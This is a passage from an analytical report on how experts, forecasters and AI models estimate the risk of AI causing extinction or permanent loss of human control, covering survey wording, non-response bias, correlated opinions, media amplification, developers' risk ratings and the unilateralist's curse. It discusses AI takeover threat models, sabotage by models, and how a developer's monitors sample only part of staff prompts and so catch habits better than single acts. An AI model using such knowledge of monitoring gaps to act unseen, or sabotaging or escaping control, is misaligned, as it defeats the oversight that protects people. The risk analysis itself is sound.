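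| Svenska Dagbladet | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control | Before 2050 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Approached by the newspaper | From low to 60–80%; some gave no estimate |

The two percentages from Cybernews add up to 63.7%. This is the share of researchers who found a risk at least somewhat plausible, not the probability of a catastrophe. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 2% could reasonably be in that group.

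### How much of the spread comes from the question

LEAP asked the same experts several questions, so its results show how much their estimates depend on the question. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 2%, about 31 times lower. Moving the deadline for the larger event from 2030 to 2100 raised the median from 0.3% to 5%, a factor of about 17.

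Two panels may roughly agree even when differences of this size can make them seem to contradict each other. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts judged the risks over several rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That is over 30 times LEAP's 0.3%. But the MIT study counted as a catastrophe any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

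LEAP's question about $100 billion in damage is a closer match. Its experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16%, in the same region as the MIT figures. (The comparison is still loose, because MIT's panel gave a separate probability for each kind of risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one would cause a catastrophe 85% of the time.)

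The gap between AI Impacts and LEAP is also smaller than it first appears. AI Impacts' median of 10% is five times LEAP's figure for 2050 but only twice its figure for 2100, which is the closer comparison because AI Impacts set no deadline. Each survey also covers outcomes that the other excludes. A permanent AI takeover that did not kill many people would count only for AI Impacts, while a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to recover would count only for LEAP.

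The choice of average matters as well. The answers to AI Impacts' question have a median of 10% but a mean of 18.3%, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A journalist could truthfully report the average researcher's estimate as either 10% or 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the answers as 1%, 10% and 25%.

Researchers' answers can also differ greatly between questions that ought to have similar answers. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why there is a 56-year gap. Answers to its questions about extinction vary less, and the three versions it used in 2023 all had medians of 5% or 10%.

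Better wording won't remove all of the disagreement, because some remains even when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts, in which the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The institute chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between the groups isn't the typical spread among experts.

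AIRO and LEAP also use nearly the same question, yet the AI models' median for 2050 is three times the experts'. The two groups differ mostly on the risk from AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the median was 8.5% for the models and 4.2% for the experts. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.5% and 2.2% for all other causes, although subtracting medians gives only a rough guide.

### Non-response

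People who choose to take part in a survey can have very different opinions from people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the mean was 16.2%. The wording and dates differed a little, but people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

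AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach from a defined list, which is much better than polling an audience, but only 10% replied in 2024. One reader, commenting on Grace's forum post about the previous round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how much this could matter:

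error of the sample mean = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f)

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between answering and the opinion held. To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people who answer and 0 for those who don't. The respondents' mean differs from the population's mean by the covariance of R with opinion, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula.

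If 1,000 of 10,000 people reply, f is 0.1 and the square root is 3, so a correlation of 0.05 produces an error of 0.15σ. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals 0.15σ when m is about 44. The 1,000 replies are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 44 people.

A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.05 between being worried and replying to a survey. If half the population is worried, this happens when 11.5% of the worried people and 8.5% of the others reply. Nobody could detect that difference from the replies alone.

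The formula also shows why a bigger survey isn't always a better one. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. But their response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods. With a correlation of 0.05 in every case, the surveys compare as follows:

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Equivalent random sample |
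|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 71 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2,052 | 10.3% | 46 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 4% | 17 |

The true correlations are unknown. They probably differ, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked about a wide range of issues and their invitation may have attracted a different mix of people.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 1,489 researchers gave a mean of 18.2% across the three versions of the question. If the standard deviation of opinions is 23 percentage points (an assumed figure), a correlation of 0.05 between researchers' opinions and whether they replied would put the mean off by 3.4 points. The true mean could then be 14.8% if worried researchers were more likely to reply, or 21.6% if they were less likely to. The usual margin of error for 1,489 random answers would be only 1.2 points either way.

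The median is fragile because only 51% of those researchers gave 10% or more. The same correlation would produce an error of about 7 points in that share. If only 44% of all the researchers invited would have given 10% or more, their median would be below 10%.

Many people answer in round numbers, which helps explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the middle of the distribution lies between a large group at 5% and another at 10%, a small change in opinion or in who replies can move the median from one to the other.

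Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey gives only a very wide range for the share of the population who would answer 10% or more. The true share is about 5% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and 95% if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires evidence about the 90% who didn't reply.

### How AI Impacts checked for non-response bias

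AI Impacts collected some of that evidence for its 2023 survey. It had tried to prevent the bias by writing to each researcher individually, paying people to take part and sending many reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

It then looked at whether people left when they learned what the survey was about. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. So very few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions, though these figures don't cover the much larger number who never opened the survey.

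AI Impacts compared demographic details for those people. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the population, so if their average estimate were 5 points lower than men's, for example, correcting for their lower participation would change the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower participation would raise the estimate.

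These checks are reassuring about gender and region, but people of the same gender and education can still disagree widely about AI risk. A more direct check was to look at respondents with little prior interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

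This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. It's weaker evidence about researchers who think the subject is silly, since they might have thought little about it and also deleted the invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be about 10% of non-respondents. In 2023 that would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. If they had all answered zero, and the other non-respondents had answered like the respondents, the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 14.8%.

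The survey supports the claim that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, and AI Impacts gives this as one of its main reasons for asking. People were clearly wrong when they used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey doesn't support fine distinctions, such as whether the typical researcher would say 5% or 10%.

The AI Impacts survey also covers only people who publish. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues it draws from.

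### Answers that aren't independent

Even a perfect survey of researchers' opinions could be poor evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. If researchers all learned their views from the same few sources, they could all be wrong in the same way, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct the error.

In Svenska Dagbladet's survey, the three most pessimistic answers came from mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, who put the risk between 60% and 80%. If opinions were unrelated to workplace, the chance that these three would be the most pessimistic of the 50 people would be 1 in 19,600. Other groups of colleagues would have been just as striking, but even if the 50 had come from ten workplaces with five people each, the chance that the top three would share a workplace would be only about 1 in 200.

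The three may have discussed the subject and convinced one another, or read the same books. The newspaper may also have approached them because they were already known for their views. They could still be right, and they may have studied the arguments more closely than most people, but their answers provide less evidence than answers from three strangers. If the correlation between colleagues' errors were 0.8, the formula for effective sample size used earlier for test runs would make the three answers equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions.

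They could still have a large influence on an average. At 70% each, three people out of 50 add 4.2 percentage points to the mean. Omni also mentions a group who thought there was too little knowledge to make an estimate. If 20 of the 50 gave no number for that reason, the average would leave them out, and the three would add 7 points to the mean of the remaining 30.

Weaker connections also matter when a whole profession shares them. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the effective sample size approaches 1/r as more people answer. If r is 0.05, 1,580 researchers would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and so would a million. AI researchers read many of the same papers and follow the same public arguments, so a correlation of at least 0.05 seems likely, though nobody can measure it for an event that hasn't happened.

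AI models have even more in common. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. According to the paper, these answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. If that data included researchers' estimates of 10%, a model's own answer of 10% is almost no additional evidence.

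AIRO's models may reason more carefully than that, but there are only four of them: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have given estimates between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model replaced one of the three higher ones and gave the same estimate as Opus 5, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%. A change of that size on the dashboard could easily reflect a new model rather than new information about the world.

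In a Financial Times column on 23 September, Tim Harford gave AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, though the institute had reported 6% twelve days earlier. He doesn't explain the difference, but the institute updates the dashboard regularly.

### Estimates that reach the news

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Newspapers around the world reported his post.

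The post adds very little evidence about what experts think. In December 2024, 26% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a probability of at least 25%. If ten of them were picked at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one had given a number that high. A reporter who wanted an alarming estimate could have found one in any month since, whether researchers were becoming more or less worried. A researcher's post putting the risk at 0.5% is unlikely to make the front page.

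Harford says it's unclear why this post in particular drew such a strong reaction. He suggests that its timing, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, or its exclamation mark may have helped. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also just resigned with a public warning. These factors can help an estimate spread regardless of whether it's right.

The estimate changed as it spread. A summary in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and moves the deadline to "this decade", though the article itself has the original wording. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his claim as a 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so keeping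 the 10% with the earlier deadline more than doubles the claimed risk for that period.

Shendruk mainly objects that all such numbers are hunches expressed as percentages, and that averaging many of them only produces another hunch. Her table of famous estimates gives no deadlines and runs from "more than 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several of the people in it are well known partly because of their views on AI risk, so the table is a poor guide to opinion among people who work in the field.

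Hubinger seems to disagree with the LEAP experts about the risk itself, because different wording can't account for the gap between their estimates. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so his probability for LEAP's event must be above 10% by 2036. The median LEAP expert gives it 2% by 2050.

Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher, said in the same week that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 1% or 30%. The word "now" is more informative because it suggests that he has changed his mind, which may reflect new evidence. But researchers who become less worried rarely make headlines, so a forecaster who counts only the changes she reads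 about will see opinion moving toward greater worry.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Some forecasts of AI progress can already be scored, unlike forecasts of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts' surveys show the same pattern. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but all three revisions brought the date closer. This is only weak evidence of a bias, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The surveys also drew on different groups of researchers, and we can't yet tell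 which date is most accurate because no such machine exists.

Surveys may also predict human-level AI too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the tendency of older predictions to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. The 2024 estimate of 18 years fits that pattern, but the 2016 estimate of 45 years doesn't. The paper also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

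*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, acknowledges in a passage quoted by Shendruk that subject experts have often forecast poorly and that these respondents show signs of doing so. AI models have a better record on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. But a benchmark can score forecasts only on questions that have been settled, and forecasting those is a very different task from estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

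If experts underestimated how fast AI would progress, their estimates of catastrophe may also be too low, and LEAP's conditional forecasts suggest by how much. The median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress by 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, an overall estimate of 2% would correspond to a 25% chance of rapid progress. Raising that chance to 75% would raise the overall estimate to 4%.

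AIRO's models forecast a smaller effect over a shorter period. When each forecast assumed that the leading AI model would do unusually well on a capability index six months later, the estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

These calculations depend on how the institute describes each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the wording of the slow scenario, in which AI can already do fairly standard household and factory tasks by the end of 2030. No scenario matches the view of a forecaster who expects less than that, so her conditional estimates may be hard to interpret.

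Experts who misjudged how fast AI would progress could still be right about how dangerous it is. In their written explanations, LEAP's forecasters largely agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act. Rapid gains on coding or mathematics benchmarks don't refute that expectation, because it is about politics.

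Two people can expect rapid AI progress but disagree about whether AI will remain under control or cause a catastrophe. Rapid progress supports both of their views about speed equally, so we can't use it to decide who is right about the outcome.

Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a better test. The disaster LEAP asks about, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, could happen within a few years, and how governments respond would be evidence on the point the forecasters disagree about. Participants in the institute's adversarial collaboration looked for questions like this, which would be settled by 2030 and change their minds the most.

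## How the forecaster's own position affects the estimate

Two forecasters can use the same formula and reference class and still disagree because they have seen different evidence. What a forecaster sees depends a good deal on where she works, and people don't end up in their jobs at random.

| Position | Sees | Doesn't see | How people come to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Unreleased models, internal tests and monitoring | Other developers' unpublished records, and whatever their own monitoring misses | They apply, and they choose to stay |
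| Evaluator working for the developer | Private documents and answers that the developer shares | Whatever the developer withholds or doesn't know | The developer picks the evaluator |
| Independent evaluator | How models behave in its own tests, and traces that agents leave in public | Training and internal use, and often unreleased models | People who suspect a danger set out to test for it |
| Outside forecaster | Published reports, news, surveys, the history of other technologies | Anything unpublished | Interest in the subject, or a good forecasting record |

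Staff know less about their own company than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), automatic monitors in February 2026 sampled at least 10% of the prompts that most staff gave to its coding tool. At 10%, a single bad prompt has a 10% chance of being sampled, while the chance of sampling at least one of 22 independent bad prompts is 90%. The monitors were therefore much better able to catch a habit than a single serious act. Anthropic also said it hadn't tested the monitors end to end. US congressman Casar's office (2026) noted in a letter that the earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic had found by July went unnoticed for about three months.

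METR worked closely with Anthropic in the spring of 2026 while reviewing the part of the company's February report about automated research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR saw an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey, all under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto publication. A company with that power could hide every unfavourable review, but Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. The published review was quite critical, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

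METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. An outside forecaster could see much of this evidence too, but she is at a greater disadvantage with newer models, and METR's conclusion didn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

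An evaluator can also compare companies, which a single company's staff can't do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in an assessment of the agents they use internally. The comparison includes only developers that agreed to take part.

The same organisation can move between positions. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report using only the report itself. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust overseeing Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. Independent evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute choose their own tests, but they may know little about how a developer trains its models or uses them internally.

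### Alarm among developers' staff

In September 2026, several researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports facts that support two readings of such warnings. Staff use new models weeks before the public does and see early data on future models months ahead, so they may be reacting to real evidence that outsiders can't yet see. The warnings may also reflect their social circle and prior views, since they spend their evenings and weekends with people who think about AI as much as they do, and many took the job because they were already worried.

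Suppose that 60% of a safety team were worried on the day they joined, and that working with the models raises that to 75% if the models are dangerous but leaves it at 60% if they aren't. Hearing that a team member is worried is then very weak evidence that the models are dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.6, or 1.25. If the company had instead hired people of whom only 10% were worried, and working with dangerous models raised that to 50%, the ratio would be 0.5/0.1, or 5.

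Selection also removes worried people from AI companies, so those who remain may be calmer than the full group of people who have seen the same evidence. In their 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer mention an exodus of the most concerned people from these companies. Others never apply because they think nobody should build the systems these companies are developing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, so a survey of its staff the following week would have missed him.

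A developer could learn more by asking new employees for their risk estimates on their first day and again after they have worked with an unreleased model. If they arrived worried and their estimates didn't change, selection explains their worry better than exposure to the model does. If their estimates rose, the cause could be the model or conversations with colleagues. To separate these effects, the developer could compare them with employees who joined with similar views and work in the same office but have no access to the model. If estimates rise from 20% to 30% among staff with access and from 20% to 26% among staff without it, access accounts for about 4 points of the rise.

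Outsiders can run a rougher test when the model comes out. If its abilities caused the alarm, independent evaluators should also become more worried once they can test it. This doesn't work for models that a developer never releases. Zvi describes one such model from Anthropic's August report, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. Anthropic's staff may have an information advantage about that model that lasts longer than a few weeks.

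Self-selection weakens the inference from "the people closest to AI are frightened" to "they must have seen something", but it doesn't show that worried staff are wrong. People who worried about AI in 2015 couldn't have been reacting to secret models, yet many of them judged its importance better than their critics did. Their arguments are public, and anyone can assess them.

### The Space Shuttle

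People inside the same organisation can disagree about a risk by a factor of a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 break-up of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

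NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The exact 95% confidence interval for the loss rate is 0.18% to 5.2%, which includes the engineers' estimate of 1% but not the managers' estimate of 0.001%. The probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights would be 24% if the engineers were right and about 1 in 1.1 million if the managers were right.

The managers had little reason to notice their error beforehand. Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight, and 24 successes in a row would happen 79% of the time if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight. Those successes favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Feynman found that officials nevertheless treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on previous flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In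 an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three", even though the design allowed for no erosion.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
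| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers knew the Space Shuttle's engines well, but they estimated a risk 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did. The most independent forecaster, who put the risk at 1 or 2 in 100 per flight, wasn't necessarily the most accurate. The engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, a record that would occur 26% of the time if the risk of such a loss were 1 in 100 per flight and 7% of the time if it were 2 in 100.

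The Shuttle is also a selected example. Commissions investigate organisations that have had disasters, so we rarely read about managers whose low estimates were correct. The Shuttle case shows that people with excellent access to information can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

### Developers' ratings of their own risk

Anthropic rates its own risks in words. In February 2026, it called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low." It called the risk "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by its models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

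NASA's managers at least gave a number, so Feynman could work out what it implied and others could check it against later flights. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and they might never discover that they disagreed. Collman and his co-authors wanted developers to publish probabilities even if they were guesses. They argued that companies avoid this partly because an honest total would discourage investors and alarm governments. A number with no record to support it can also mislead, as the managers' did, but it is easier to challenge than a phrase like "very low".

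Information can also change before it reaches the people who write the rating. Anthropic based its February rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Five people initially answered something else. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of them had never directly answered the question.

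The follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other eleven had misread the question and wrongly given the reassuring answer, nobody would have found out. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But even 16 sincere answers of "below 50%" are compatible with a chance of 40%.

Anthropic has been more willing than NASA's managers were to list the weaknesses in its case, and it raised a risk rating before any disaster occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Zvi, Anthropic's argument still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

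The same article describes a failure that lasted eleven months while staff had full access. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off in the contractors' chats. Anthropic's February report listed those filters among its main protections against such weapons, though they had already been off in those chats for about nine months.

### When a developer can call itself safer than its peers

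A developer sees its own safeguards in detail and its competitors' only in outline, which tends to make it look safer than its competitors. It also knows about its own unpublished incidents but not theirs, which has the opposite effect. Neither comparison is fair unless someone examines all the companies in the same way.

Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting intuitive estimates can be applied to a developer's estimate of its own risk. Suppose similar developers have a 10% risk of a serious accident, and one of them puts its own risk at 2%, citing its careful staff. If such judgements have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes, its corrected estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (2 − 10), or 7.6%. To justify 2%, it needs evidence that its particular precautions prevent accidents and that its competitors lack them. A general sense of being careful is not enough, since its competitors probably have that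 too.

Anthropic rates both the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. Even an accurate rating would be little help in estimating the total risk to humanity if the company were the safest in a dangerous industry.

### The unilateralist's curse

How much one developer's mistake matters depends on who else can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who each want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects them all, and each judges that step independently, with some error. If the step is a bad idea, the person who takes it will be whoever made the largest error in its favour. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought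 a few would do little harm and brought them in, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five developers each estimate the risk of training a powerful new system. The true risk is 10%, and their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages:

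10 − 1.163 × 5 ≈ 4.2%

If each developer goes ahead when its own estimate is below 5%, each has a probability p of about 16% of doing so. The probability that at least one of N developers goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For five developers that is 58%, and for ten it is 82%. None of them is reckless or biased.

Real developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so their errors are partly shared. If r is the correlation between any two developers' errors, the lowest estimate averages 10 − 5.8 × √(1 − r):

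| Correlation between errors | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 26% |
| 1 | 10% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because the most optimistic developer is closer to the rest. But they also make agreement less reassuring. All five developers would wrongly go ahead about 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent, but 16% of the time if their errors were identical, with no dissenter to warn them.

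A shared bias makes the problem worse. If commercial pressure makes every estimate 3 percentage points too low and the errors are otherwise independent, the lowest estimate averages 1.2% and the chance that somebody goes ahead rises to 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The developers could share their evidence, although this may not settle the matter. They could hold a majority vote, which in the example with independent errors cuts the chance of going ahead from 58% to about 3%. With identical errors the chance stays at 16%, because everyone votes the same way. Or each developer could correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the risk would be if its estimate were the lowest of the five. With independent errors and no other information, that means adding about 6 points. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it is a mistake to apply the curse to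 agents of every kind.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, that dissidents and inventors often did good by acting when most of their peers disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. AI developers face strong pressure to move quickly, so in their case the curse probably adds to an existing bias.

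The same arithmetic can also inflate warnings. If five equally informed people estimate a risk that is really 10%, and only the most worried one speaks to the press, the published figure will average about 16%.

### Disagreement between equally informed people

Some philosophers say that when two equally capable forecasters see the same evidence and reach very different estimates, each should move towards the other's view. Suppose two equally careful bookkeepers add up the same receipts and get different totals. Before comparing totals, each would have said that the other was no more likely to make a mistake. The disagreement alone gives neither a reason to think that the other made the mistake, so both should lose confidence.

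Other philosophers say that a person may keep her own reading of the evidence when a peer disagrees. If she has reasoned well and her peer hasn't, the evidence still supports her conclusion, and splitting the difference would give his mistake as much weight as her good reasoning. Another problem with the rule of moving toward a peer's view is that able philosophers disagree about it, so someone who followed it strictly would have to become less confident in it.

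The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities, and who have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates, can't end up with different estimates. If two forecasters still disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed. One forecaster may have evidence she can't share, as staff under nondisclosure agreements often do, or the two may have started from different probabilities, which in forecasts of AI risk can simply mean different reference classes.

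The halfway point between two forecasts depends on how they are averaged. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

A forecaster has the strongest reason to move towards other people's estimates when the disagreement comes from judgements that nobody can check, such as how closely AI resembles an invasive species. She has a better reason to keep her own estimate if she can point to a specific error in theirs, such as counting the same incident twice. Either way, it helps to publish her own estimate separately from any figure she has adjusted towards other people's, because otherwise anyone who averages the estimates will count some opinions twice.

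A forecaster can also hold a belief without acting on it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for someone who could act alone. For example, a developer's chief scientist could keep believing that a system is safe and still accept a joint decision not to train it.

### When special information justifies leaving the broad class

Anyone who knows a case well can list ways it differs from the rest of its class. For each difference, the forecaster needs to ask how often the cases that ended badly shared it.

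Suppose 10% of similar developers will have a serious accident, and one of them has passed its own safety review. If 99% of safe developers and 90% of those heading for an accident pass such reviews, passing lowers its estimated risk only to 9.2%. If it had instead passed an outside test that 90% of safe developers but only 20% of the others pass, its estimated risk would fall to 2.4%. If that test were secret, the developer could still lower its own estimate by the same amount, but outsiders would also have to consider whether they would have heard about a failure.

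The Shuttle's range safety officer estimated the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets from nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman adjusted this figure in steps. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, after excluding early flights in which engineers were still finding faults. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. NASA officials rejected the reference class because the Shuttle carried people, and said that its chance of success was therefore "necessarily very close to 1.0".

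Each Shuttle launch used two solid rocket boosters, so the 135 missions made 270 booster flights, and one booster failed catastrophically, on Challenger. It is hard to tell from that record whether the failure rate per booster flight was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If the rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one failure would have been about 0.3%.

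## Typicality arguments about our place in history

Some philosophers and physicists think a forecaster can learn about humanity's future from how early she comes in the order of human births. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) cites an estimate that about 109 billion people have lived so far. If humanity settles the galaxy, many trillions more could follow, and everyone alive today would be among the first. If humanity ends soon, people alive today have a fairly ordinary place in the order. Proponents of the Doomsday Argument treat the forecaster as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and conclude that humanity will probably end much sooner than other evidence suggests.

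### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats the forecaster as a random member of all actual observers in her reference class. For a hypothesis H and a property F, such as a particular birth rank:

P(she has F | H) = members of her class with F if H is true / all members of her class if H is true

Her existence alone doesn't change the probability of H.

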